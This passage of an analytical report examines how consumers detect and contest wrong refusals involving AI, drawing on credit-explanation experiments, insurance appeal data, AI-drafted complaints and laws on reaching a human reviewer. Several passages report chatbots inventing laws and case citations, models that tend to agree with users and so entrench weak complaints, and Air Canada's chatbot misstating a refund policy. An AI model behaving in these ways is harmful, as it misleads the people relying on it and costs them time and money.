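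The researchers would also vary what participants hear about the agent's authority. In each half, a third would hear that the agent can change the result, a third that it cannot, and a third nothing about it. Both statements would be true. For the last group, the researchers would randomly assign whether the agent has any discretion, so that they could compare participants' beliefs with the facts.

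Participants would first estimate how likely it is that anyone will change the decision and, separately, how likely it is that this agent will. They could then accept the refusal or spend a few minutes contesting it. The researchers would record who contested it, who succeeded and whether the original refusal was wrong. Without that last check, an arrangement that merely encouraged people to contest correct refusals could look like an improvement.

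The main comparison is among participants who are told nothing about the agent's authority. The persuasion prediction is that they will think the refusal is more likely to be overturned when the agent is a person, and the messenger prediction is that they will think it less likely. If the difference disappears among participants who know what the agent can do, it came from guesses about the agent's discretion. If it remains, something else about dealing with a person must matter, such as the hope of sympathy.

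The researchers would need about 355 people in each of the six groups, or 2,130 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share who contest the refusal, at the usual 5% significance level. The employees should be real people in a live conversation, since Kagan and colleagues found that customers avoided a chatbot somewhat more in a live chat than when they saw only labels.

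Another group could deal with an employee who decided to refuse after reading the system's recommendation. That employee has more discretion than one who only delivers the system's refusal, but may be reluctant to admit a mistake. Comparing this group with the one whose employee delivers the system's refusal and can change it would show whether customers prefer to argue with the person who decided or with someone who has no decision of their own to defend.

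## Whether consumers can recognise a wrong decision and get it reversed

A customer has little reason to argue until she suspects the refusal is wrong. She over-relies on a wrong decision if she accepts it without complaint, and under-relies on a correct one if she contests it. Reliance is a behaviour, so the customer with the kettle over-relies even if she suspects a mistake but decides £40 is not worth the trouble. A customer who stays silent may therefore have missed the error or expected a complaint to achieve nothing.

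### Explaining a credit refusal

An explanation might help people notice errors. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), an FCA research note, tested this with 8,860 UK adults. Participants imagined they had applied for a credit card. For each of five applications, they read the applicant's profile and a letter giving the lender's decision, then accepted or challenged the decision. They knew that an algorithm had helped the lender and could make mistakes, and they earned money for correct answers.

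The lender had correctly accepted one application, correctly rejected another and wrongly rejected three. In one of the wrong rejections, the algorithm's data included a debt collection account that the applicant did not have. In another, the algorithm used only debt collection accounts and not the applicant's income of £180,000. In the third, it used several facts but not the applicant's income of £280,000.

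The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of explanation:

- The data-centric explanation listed all the data available to the algorithm, with its source and the average for past applicants. It did not show how the algorithm used the data.
- The features-based explanation listed only the facts the algorithm had considered, how important each was, and whether it helped or hurt the application.
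- The combination listed the same facts with their importance and effect, and added the sources and averages.
- The fullest explanation was the combination plus the exact rule that had produced the result.

The table shows how many people judged each decision correctly with three of these.

| | Data-centric | Combination | Combination plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 96% | 97% | 97% |
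| Correct rejection | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| Rejection based on wrong data | 92% | 95% | 93% |
| Rejection based on one fact | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| Rejection that ignored income | 51% | 36% | 31% |
| All five decisions | 82% | 79% | 75% |

The features-based explanation also did worse than the data-centric one, by 3 points overall and 11 points when the algorithm ignored income.

Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people because its algorithm ignores their income. At these rates, about 490 would let the error stand after reading the data-centric explanation, and about 690 after reading the fullest one. (These figures include people who answered "I don't know" and a few who dropped out, because the researchers counted both as wrong. At a real bank, an applicant who doesn't know what to think would probably do nothing.)

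At most 6% or 7% of participants challenged the correct rejection, whichever explanation they read. The fullest explanation therefore made people worse at telling wrong rejections from correct ones, not just less willing to complain. The gap between the shares who challenged each fell from about 45 percentage points to about 25. Yet the share who felt confident about disagreeing with a wrong decision was 4 points higher, and the share who thought they had enough information was 16 points higher.

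In the experiment, three of the four rejections were wrong. If only 100 of a lender's 1,000 rejections were wrong, and all 100 ignored income, 51 of those 100 applicants would challenge their rejection after the data-centric explanation. Up to about 60 of the 900 applicants whom the lender had rightly rejected would also challenge. A little under half of the challenges would be justified, compared with about a third after the fullest explanation.

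### Two hypotheses about the results

Belton and colleagues hypothesise that a false entry may be easier to spot in a short list. The data-centric letter listed everything the algorithm could have used. This would explain why the combination helped slightly with wrong data.

For the other errors, they suggest that showing people the algorithm's logic leads them to check whether the lender followed it rather than whether it made sense. The rule for the applicant who earned £280,000 shows how this could happen. It rejected people who had no recent debt collection accounts but had a late payment, had paid off 2% of their credit or less, and were using more than 78% of their limit. This applicant had one late payment, had paid off 2% and was using 80%. Anyone who checked the rule would find that the lender had applied it correctly, but would see no reminder of the applicant's income.

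The last two columns support this hypothesis, because their letters differed only in the rule. Adding the rule reduced successful challenges by 12 points when the algorithm had relied on one fact and by 5 points when it had ignored income. But in the income case, most of the decline, about 15 points, appeared even without the rule. The data-centric letter listed the applicant's income next to the £43,166 average for past applicants, while the fuller letters left income out because the algorithm hadn't used it. The income was still in the profile, but participants may have overlooked it there, so the fuller letters may have done harm partly by omitting the most useful fact.

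Challenging a decision may not be enough to get it changed. The letters reproduced in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) warned that the lender would reconsider only for a "valid, appropriate reason". Participants who challenged picked their reason from a list. When the algorithm had ignored income, 61% of challengers who read the data-centric explanation picked the right reason, compared with 44% of those who read the fullest one. Multiplying these figures by the share of each group who challenged gives about 31% and 14% of all participants in those groups, so the fullest explanation cut well-founded challenges by more than half compared with the data-centric one.

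When the decision was based on wrong data, the fullest explanation worked best by the same calculation. About 64% of participants who read the data-centric letter both challenged the decision and knew why it was wrong, compared with 73% of those who read the fullest letter. Explaining how an algorithm decides can therefore help people correct wrong data while discouraging them from questioning the algorithm's logic.

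Many participants also misunderstood who had made the decision. According to the letters, the algorithm only helped credit officers find risky applications. In the data-centric group, 46% chose the correct description, in which the algorithm compares applicants and flags risky ones for manual review. Among those who read the rule, the share was 12 points lower. Some of the wrong answers mentioned manual review too, so not everyone who chose one thought that no human was involved. Still, a printed rule may make a decision look more automatic than it is.

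The algorithm was a decision tree, a simple model whose rules fit in a sentence or two. A generative model has no such rules to show consumers, and its explanation of its own decision may be inaccurate. The applicants were also hypothetical. A real applicant who earns £280,000 is unlikely to forget their income, and has more at stake than a small payment for a right answer. But the researchers had warned participants about errors and paid them to look for them, which a bank would not do.

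### Explanations that help with a second attempt

A customer who can try again may not need to contest the first decision. Tomaino, Abdulhalim and colleagues (2020) compared explanations of how an algorithm decides with explanations of its purpose in *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm*. In one of their online experiments, described by INSEAD Knowledge, people took a visual perception test. When participants could retake the test, those who learned where they had gone wrong were more satisfied and more likely to retake it than those who were told only the purpose or given no explanation. When they could not retake it, the two kinds of explanation were equally satisfying, and both were more satisfying than none.

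This is consistent with the FCA experiment. People who reapply try to satisfy the rule, but they may need to question it if they want to contest the decision. The applicant who earned £280,000 could see from the fullest letter that the rule used to reject her would no longer apply if she used 78% of her credit limit or less. That is useful to know, even if it makes her less likely to complain that the rule was foolish.

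A customer returning a kettle can spot a wrong refusal more easily if the shop's system shows what it recorded about her case. If it prints "no refunds after 30 days", she may count 50 days since she bought the kettle and go home. If it prints "reason for return: unwanted", she will see immediately that it recorded the wrong reason.

An explanation of purpose can please customers without helping them. Tomaino and colleagues found that people thought such explanations were fair even when the algorithm pursued a fair goal by unfair means. In another experiment, the researchers gave participants unexpected extra questions. Participants who were told they had been singled out for more unpaid work were still more satisfied than those who got no explanation.

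The field experiment on blocked purchases raised the same worry about real customers. Adding a sentence about customers' "financial well-being" made them 7.4% less likely to contact support, which is roughly 170 of the 2,340 or so who saw it. However, the share of customers who eventually completed their purchase did not fall. This suggests that the sentence did not stop many people from completing a blocked purchase, although a loss among roughly 170 customers would be hard to detect. Support requests also took nearly two hours less to resolve.

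### How often people appeal, and how often they win

US federal rules require many health insurers to report what happens when people contest refusals. The reports do not separate decisions that involved AI from those that did not, so they show how people respond to refusals in general.

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers private plans for people in Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older Americans. Prior authorization is an insurer's approval before treatment. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), from the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers only requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers bills for treatment already given, under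 plans people buy for themselves on HealthCare.gov.

| | Share of refusals appealed | Share of appeals won |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, bills, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% |

("Won" includes partial reversals in the first row. In the last row, KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of appeals, but the totals it gives imply 63%.)

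KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives the newest figures, which are for 2025. When people appealed refusals of non-urgent requests, the largest insurers reversed 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care, which mainly serves people on low incomes, and 43% in HealthCare.gov plans. The drop in Medicare Advantage from 80.7% to 67% may not be real, because the new data cover fewer insurers and leave out urgent requests.

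Most people who were refused therefore gave up, although those who persisted often won. Many may not have known that they could appeal to an outside reviewer. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, 51% were unsure, and 9% thought they did not. In 2024, people with HealthCare.gov plans took only about 4% of their unsuccessful appeals to an outside reviewer.

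Neither the survey nor the research on hopes of persuading a human establishes that people underestimate their chances of winning an appeal. The survey covered rights rather than the odds of winning, and the research compared kinds of decision-maker rather than people's beliefs with actual results. But someone who doesn't know that an appeal exists cannot accurately judge its chances.

### Why appealed refusals are not typical

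Medicare Advantage insurers might not reverse four-fifths of their refusals if everyone appealed, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, a lot at stake, or a doctor willing to do the paperwork. Estimating how many refusals are wrong requires a random sample of all refusals, including the ones nobody appealed.

Experts reviewed a random sample of 250 prior authorization refusals from 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers for the HHS inspector general, according to the American Physical Therapy Association (APTA, 2022). *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests* (HHS OIG) reports that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules.

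As a rough calculation, patients would appeal 115 of every 1,000 refusals and win 93 of those appeals. If 13% of all refusals are wrong, that is 130 in every 1,000, of which between 37 and 130 would remain after appeals, depending on how many successful appeals corrected a wrong refusal. Even if all 130 were among the 885 refusals that nobody appealed, only 15% of those 885 would be wrong, far below the 81% success rate among appeals. Because the calculation combines an older error rate with newer appeal rates, it shows only how different appealed and unappealed refusals must be.

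A successful appeal may not mean that the original refusal was wrong. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. Similarly, a shop could be right to refuse a refund until the customer finds the receipt. Reversal rates therefore overstate how often the first decision was wrong given the evidence available at the time, although the appeal is just as valuable to the person who wins it.

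An appeal's success also depends on who will review the case next. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to look more closely at appeals, which may help explain why Medicare Advantage insurers reverse more refusals than insurers in the other two markets. Reversal rates also vary by insurer: in the 2025 Medicare Advantage data, Centene reversed more than 90% of the refusals that people appealed, and Kaiser Permanente reversed 40%.

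The nursing facility figures are harder to explain by the strength of the appealed cases alone. Patients and their providers won almost every appeal, so at least 17% of all these refusals were overturned. HHS OIG concluded that insurers had initially denied some people medically necessary care, and was concerned about the refusals that nobody appealed. A patient leaving hospital may need a place within days and be too ill to appeal.

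The average success rate of appeals can be a poor guide for someone who would not normally appeal. Disputing a $200 bill would justify up to $162 worth of time and effort if the chance of success were 81%, but only up to $30 if it were 15%. Letting a small wrong refusal stand can therefore be sensible even for someone who has spotted the error, though this is less likely when the refusal is for a hospital bed.

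### Complaints drafted with AI

Generative AI reduces the effort of complaining. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, studied 1,134,512 complaints that Americans made to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, between 2015 and 2024. They found that the use of language models rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT, and they estimate that using one raised the chance of obtaining relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9).

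People who use a model may differ from those who don't, so Shin and colleagues used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects whether people use a model but should not otherwise affect whether they get relief. Their estimate depends on that assumption. They also found signs that people whose complaints would otherwise have done worse were more likely to use a model. If so, a simple comparison would understate how much models help. Getting relief doesn't prove that a complaint was justified, since a well-written letter could also persuade a firm to settle a weak complaint.

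The advantage may come from clearer facts or from better style. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) studied style alone, in cases where AI decides the complaint. Two language models, instructed to keep every fact, rewrote complaints to the same regulator in 36 styles. The styles imitated writers of different ages, places, levels of education and social status. Three AI systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and a monetary one.

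Complaints written in older, college-educated and higher-status styles did slightly better, but among the complaints Priest had kept aside for the main test, the rate of monetary remedies never differed by more than half a percentage point between styles. Changing relevant facts, such as adding a documented bank error, had 49 to 387 times as much effect as changing the style. If these systems are typical, someone who uses a chatbot to include a forgotten date or document gains much more than someone who uses it to sound educated. The firms in Shin and colleagues' data may have responded more to polish than these systems did, but a model can also help people include facts they would have left out.

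Wording still affected individual cases. When Priest compared two versions of the same complaint, the systems' decisions on whether to award money differed between versions 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. These differences should favour each version equally often, so in about 1% to 3% of comparisons the second version would win money that the first did not. The customer cannot tell in advance which wording will work. Priest also rewrote every complaint in one standard style, which nearly removed the differences between educational and social groups in one system but did not make individual decisions more stable.

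Rewriting can also change the facts. Two other AI models checked a sample of the rewrites by GPT-4o-mini, which is a small, old model but had clear instructions not to change any facts. One checker flagged 3.3% of the sample for a factual change that could affect the remedy, and the other flagged 11.7%.

The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms without charge, describes both effects in its February response to the Mills Review, an FCA review of AI in retail finance. The Ombudsman welcomes AI that helps people organise a complaint, proofread it or overcome a language barrier, which could help vulnerable consumers in particular.

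The ombudsman service has received long, incoherent submissions that cite laws and earlier ombudsman decisions that do not exist. From a small early sample, it estimates that AI contributed to up to 35% of responses to its initial assessments. Some of those responses were clearer as a result, but others took caseworkers a long time to check, which delays other people's complaints. Some professional representatives, who may take up to 30% of any compensation, have answered a provisional decision of six to eight pages with about 200 pages containing multiple errors.

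The Financial Ombudsman Service reports that, in some types of cases, people who use AI heavily take more entrenched positions and more often ask for a final decision from an ombudsman. A customer who believes a law that a chatbot invented over-relies on the chatbot, and may then under-rely on a correct refusal by contesting it. Models that tend to agree with their users make this more likely. The customer also loses time, and may turn down a fair offer in the hope of a better one.

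If chatbots make complaining easier, people will contest more correct refusals as well as more wrong ones. When contesting the £40 kettle refusal took £4 worth of effort, it was worthwhile only if the chance of success was above 10%. If a chatbot reduces the effort to £1, that threshold falls to 2.5%. The result depends on how well people can tell wrong refusals from correct ones, and on whether the chatbot helps them do that or only helps them write the complaint.

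Customers can improve their chances by establishing the facts first. In *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*, an article for the consumer organisation Which?, Lipson advises people to learn their rights from a reliable source, give the chatbot a summary and timeline of the case, and check the draft for accuracy, length and tone. In the kettle example, the customer would find the 60-day rule before asking for a letter, because a two-line complaint that quotes the rule would probably work better than a four-page one that cites invented case law.

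The Financial Ombudsman Service receives very few complaints about firms' use of AI, although many people now use AI to complain. Firms may be making few mistakes with AI, or resolving them before they reach the ombudsman. But a customer can also complain about a refusal without knowing that AI was involved, and nobody would then count it as a complaint about AI.

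## Whether a right to reach a person solves the problem

Some customers don't notice that a refusal is wrong, and others give up because they can't find anyone to talk to. One remedy is a legal right to reach a person. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have written several versions of this right, which differ most in what that person must be able to do.

### Three positions

Some consumer advocates want a guaranteed route to a person. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026) describes a PayPal customer who lost $125 to hackers. The company's chatbot offered four times to connect her to a human but never did. Most laws on automated decisions would not help her, because they cover only "significant" or "consequential" decisions such as loans. Dutch regulators also want a general right. According to AFP's *Dutch warning over 'annoying' chatbots* (2025),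 the country's data protection authority said organisations with chatbots must always let people speak to a representative. Customers could use such a right without knowing whether an AI had made a decision.

A sceptic can reply that speaking to a person who cannot change the decision only adds delay and false reassurance. The customer waits, explains her case again and gets the same refusal. She may also believe that someone has now checked her case and so not challenge the refusal further, much as patients were less likely to want a second opinion when a professional would oversee the AI.

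A third view is that firms should be responsible for outcomes however they reached the decision. A shop that owes a refund owes it whether software, an employee or both refused it. This gives the firm a reason to choose the arrangement that makes the fewest costly mistakes, which might be full automation, but someone still has to notice the mistakes.

### An employee who approves every refusal unread

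Suppose a bank's AI recommends which loan applications to refuse, and an employee must approve each refusal before it goes out. If the employee approves them all without reading them, a person has formally made every decision but has corrected none of the wrong refusals.

The table shows how five sets of rules apply: the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the UK GDPR, the revised EU Consumer Credit Directive, the EU's AI Act and a new California law, AB 1609.

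| Rule | What triggers it | Status in December 2026 | Effect on unread approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | In force since May 2018 | They count as automated, so safeguards apply |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The same kind of decision | In force since February 2026 | The same |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | A credit assessment that involves automated processing | National rules due to apply from 20 November 2026 | The applicant can ask for a review either way |
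| AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk system, such as one that assesses credit | Starts on 2 December 2027 | Probably no breach, if the employee could have overridden the AI |
| California's AB 1609 | A customer's request for a person | Starts on 1 January 2027 | None |

### The GDPR and credit scores

Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect someone, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, notes that a firm may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When a firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

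Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, human involvement in a decision must be meaningful, "not a token review". The bank therefore can't get around the word "solely" just by saying that its employee decided. If the employee approved the decision without reading it, it still counts as solely automated. The guidelines also say that anyone who later reviews the decision needs "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision", in a passage quoted by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

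The EU's Court of Justice addressed a related loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA could argue that it had only supplied a number, while the bank could argue that its own staff had decided. The court noted, in a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". It ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract.

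The employee in the test case draws on the AI's recommendation as strongly as anyone could. However, the court was considering a score from a separate company, and it did not say how often a lender must depart from a score before the lender is no longer drawing strongly on it. An employee who overrides one refusal in 50 is therefore harder to classify than one who overrides none.

The unread approvals can be legal if an exception to Article 22 applies. The bank can then keep refusing people automatically, as long as it offers a proper review to those who ask. A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision-making under the GDPR* explains that the court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so without an exception the bank breaks the law even if no applicant complains. Rijo notes that the European Commission later tried to change this reading.

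Regulators can impose heavy fines when no person is involved in a decision. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million in August for deactivating drivers' accounts with a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French data protection authority. Uber says its policies include human reviews and that it will appeal, as Sterling (2026) reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

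It would be harder to build a case against a bank whose employee clicked "approve" each time, because a careful reviewer of a very accurate system would also approve nearly everything. A better test than counting overrides would be to mix deliberately wrong refusals in with the real ones and stop them before they reach a customer. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors would miss all five planted errors only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵), whereas an employee who approves everything without reading it would miss them every time.

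Applicants can't run such a test, but they can ask what happened. In a 2025 ruling described by Rijo, the same court said that firms must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A firm that considers these a trade secret must put that claim to the authority or court, and cannot simply refuse to answer.

### Meaningful involvement in UK law

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in the UK with Articles 22A to 22D. Firms may now automate most significant decisions, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. A decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". For such decisions, the firm must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

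The Act does not define "meaningful" exactly, and it lets ministers settle particular cases by regulation. According to the ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person should review the decision before it takes effect, have the discretion and authority to alter it, understand the system's limits and consider the relevant data. They should do this for every decision, not just in occasional spot checks. The employee in the test case may have the authority but does not do the review. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, on recruitment, gives the similar example of a manager who rejects a candidate with a click because of a low automated score.

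The same Act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. The unread approvals would not count as entirely automated under that test, because the employee had the opportunity, even though they did not use it.

The ICO distinguishes human involvement, which comes before the decision, from human intervention, which the customer asks for afterwards. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says that whoever intervenes should see all the data the system used, consider any new evidence from the customer and be able to change the result. The firm has a month to act on a request, or up to three if the case is complex.

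This distinction can work against the customer. If bank staff read every refusal briefly but genuinely, the decisions are no longer solely automated, and applicants lose the right to a review under these articles. Since people often miss an AI's errors even when they read its output, an applicant may be better off with a solely automated refusal and a proper review afterwards than with a hurried check beforehand, but only if they ask for the review.

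These articles probably don't help the customer with the kettle. Losing £40 is unlikely to count as a significant effect for most people. The draft guidance also says that a system may not be making a decision if it only applies a simple rule that a person has set, such as which payment cards a business accepts. "No refunds after 30 days" could be such a rule, but a model that interprets her description of the fault is doing more than applying a simple rule.

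The ICO's consultation on the draft closed in May 2026. In November, the ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

### Credit decisions that involve AI

The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which the EU adopted in 2023, avoids the argument about "solely" because Article 18 applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person also takes part.

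The applicant can then ask the lender for human intervention. This means the lender must clearly explain the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. It must also let the applicant express a point of view, and must review both the assessment and the decision if asked. A lender that refuses an application must also tell the applicant about the automated processing and the right to a human assessment.

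Under this rule, it does not matter how carefully the employee read the file, or whether they read it at all, so the applicant does not have to prove what happened inside the bank. Article 18 does not specify what authority the reviewer needs, but a lender can hardly review a decision through someone who cannot change it. The directive does not stop the bank from sending refusals that no employee has read, and it covers only credit, generally up to €100,000.

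### Automation bias in the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act is unusual because it names a psychological tendency, automation bias. The European Commission's official text requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and "disregard, override or reverse" its output.

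All of these requirements concern what the employee is able to do. If the bank's software explains its recommendations, warns about over-reliance and has a working override button, the fact that an employee never presses the button does not show that the design breaches Article 14. Article 26 separately requires the firms that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A bank that gives its employee 2,000 refusals a day to review could find it harder to comply with Article 26.

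The Act sets stricter rules for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. A similar rule for loan refusals would prohibit staff from approving a refusal without reading the case, but it would make every refusal slower and more expensive, including the correct ones.

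Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law's focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The evidence on employees supports their point about context. A developer can add a warning to the screen but cannot change a pay scheme that rewards staff for finishing quickly.

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses whose rules now start in December 2027. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, attributes the delay to late technical standards and the late creation of national authorities.

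### Fifteen minutes to a person in California

California's law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *AB 1609* (2026), published by the legislation tracker GovBuddy, reproduces the text that the governor signed on 28 September. During business hours, customers must be able to ask for a human agent through a simple feature on the business's customer service platform. The business must then make a good-faith effort either to connect them within 15 minutes or to offer an appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep each later wait under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour.

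The Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026), the bill's author, argued that consumers often spend hours in automated systems without getting meaningful help. Opponents objected mainly to an earlier version, which set limits of five minutes for a connection and ten minutes for the total wait. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) accepted that reaching a human can be difficult but called these limits too rigid. CalChamber (2026), writing for a coalition of businesses, objected that the bill was not limited to paid services. The final law has longer limits and leaves out services that offer a free version.

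The law defines an agent as a natural person who provides customer service or support for the business, but does not require the agent to have any authority. The bank would comply even if the person an applicant reached in four minutes could only read the refusal aloud, or was the same employee who had approved it without reading it. Time in "escalation queues" counts towards the one-hour limit, but the law does not require the business to have anyone to whom the agent can escalate a case.

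Suppose 100 wrongly refused customers ask for a person and all reach one on time. If 20 of them reach an agent with discretion to change the decision, and such agents recognise and correct 80% of errors, 16 customers get the right result. A shorter wait would not change that number, but giving every agent discretion would raise it to 80. Wider discretion would also lead to more payments to people who are not owed them. It would cost less to require agents who cannot change a decision to transfer the customer to someone who can.

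Other American rules are closer to that. Elliott reports that starting in January 2027, a Colorado law will let consumers ask for a review by a trained person who can overturn the decision, but only for consequential decisions. California's new privacy rules let businesses offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the result instead of an opt-out from significant automated decisions.

A person without authority can still be useful. She can explain the refusal, correct a wrong date in the file or tell the customer where to appeal. She would also have freed the PayPal customer from the loop. The law has affected the companies that sell customer-service software. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) says several are building transfers to a person into their products, and one of them, Zendesk, no longer charges for AI conversations that a human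 finishes.

Enforcement may be weak, however. Customers cannot sue under the law, and public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. For the smallest business covered, $5,000 is 0.001% of annual revenue.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In a 2024 Canadian case, Air Canada was held responsible for wrong information from the chatbot on its website. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him that he could book at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel.

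Moffatt over-relied on the chatbot, but the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found his reliance reasonable. Air Canada argued that he could have checked the linked page. The tribunal replied that he had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. It also rejected what it took to be a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

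Moffatt reached a person before he went to the tribunal. An Air Canada representative admitted in an email that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay the refund. About 15 months after he bought the tickets, the tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or about C$812 with interest and fees.

The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned false information rather than a refusal by an AI. But under the same reasoning, a bank that wrongly refuses something it owes could not escape liability by blaming its software or the employee who approved the refusal. Loans are different because a bank usually has no duty to lend to a particular applicant. An applicant refused by mistake may therefore have no loss to claim, and needs a right to a review instead.

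Moffatt also had a screenshot and the persistence to use it. When few customers complain, a firm that pays only those who do can profit from its mistakes. Suppose a shop wrongly refuses 100 refunds of £40, and its customers appeal and win as often as Medicare Advantage patients, who appeal 11.5% of denials and win 81% of those appeals. About nine customers would get their money, so the shop would pay out about £370 and keep more than £3,600. To remove the gain, it would have to pay each successful customer about £430, or find and repay the others.

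### What regulators and consumer groups propose

Regulators can look for mistakes that nobody has reported. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a July report for the FCA, describes five roles for a person who works with AI: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver authorises actions that the AI has prepared, as the employee in the test case does. Mills expects more staff to become approvers and then observers, who watch results and step in when something goes wrong. He says firms will need a clearer account of what human oversight involves.

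Mills would keep the existing accountability framework. It includes the Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives answerable for parts of the business. Under these rules, the bank cannot pass responsibility for unread approvals to the AI or to a junior employee. Mills also recommends that the FCA monitor the shift to more autonomous models, adapt its rules as needed and use AI to spot harm across many firms at once. The FCA's leadership will decide which of his seven recommendations to adopt.

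This approach works only for firms that the FCA regulates. Mills reports that about 26% of consumers trust general-purpose chatbots for financial advice, and that few realise they would have no formal route to redress if the advice was bad. He therefore also wants the FCA to reconsider which services it regulates.

The Dutch regulators combine a right to reach a person with duties on firms over how their chatbots behave. They told firms to make clear when customers are talking to a machine and to prevent evasive or incorrect answers. They also asked the European Commission for design guidelines to make chatbots "fair, recognisable, and accessible".

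*Consumer Welfare in the Age of Generative AI*, a June 2026 paper from the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, proposes obligations under five headings, including consumer control and "accountability and remedy". It draws on a 2025 survey of 4,073 US adults. When asked what would make them trust a financial company's use of AI more, 53% chose being able to opt out of AI-based decisions, 51% chose independent audits and 50% chose a simple way to dispute or appeal.

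An opt-out would make the bank's employee assess the application without the AI, which could help or hurt the applicant, depending on whether the employee or the AI is more accurate. An appeal would help applicants who suspect a mistake. Consumer Reports suggests judging redress by whether consumers can identify the harm, understand its cause and obtain a remedy. The loan applicant may be unable to identify the harm, because a refusal that nobody read looks the same as one an employee considered carefully. An auditor could recheck a random sample of the bank's refusals and find mistakes without waiting for complaints.
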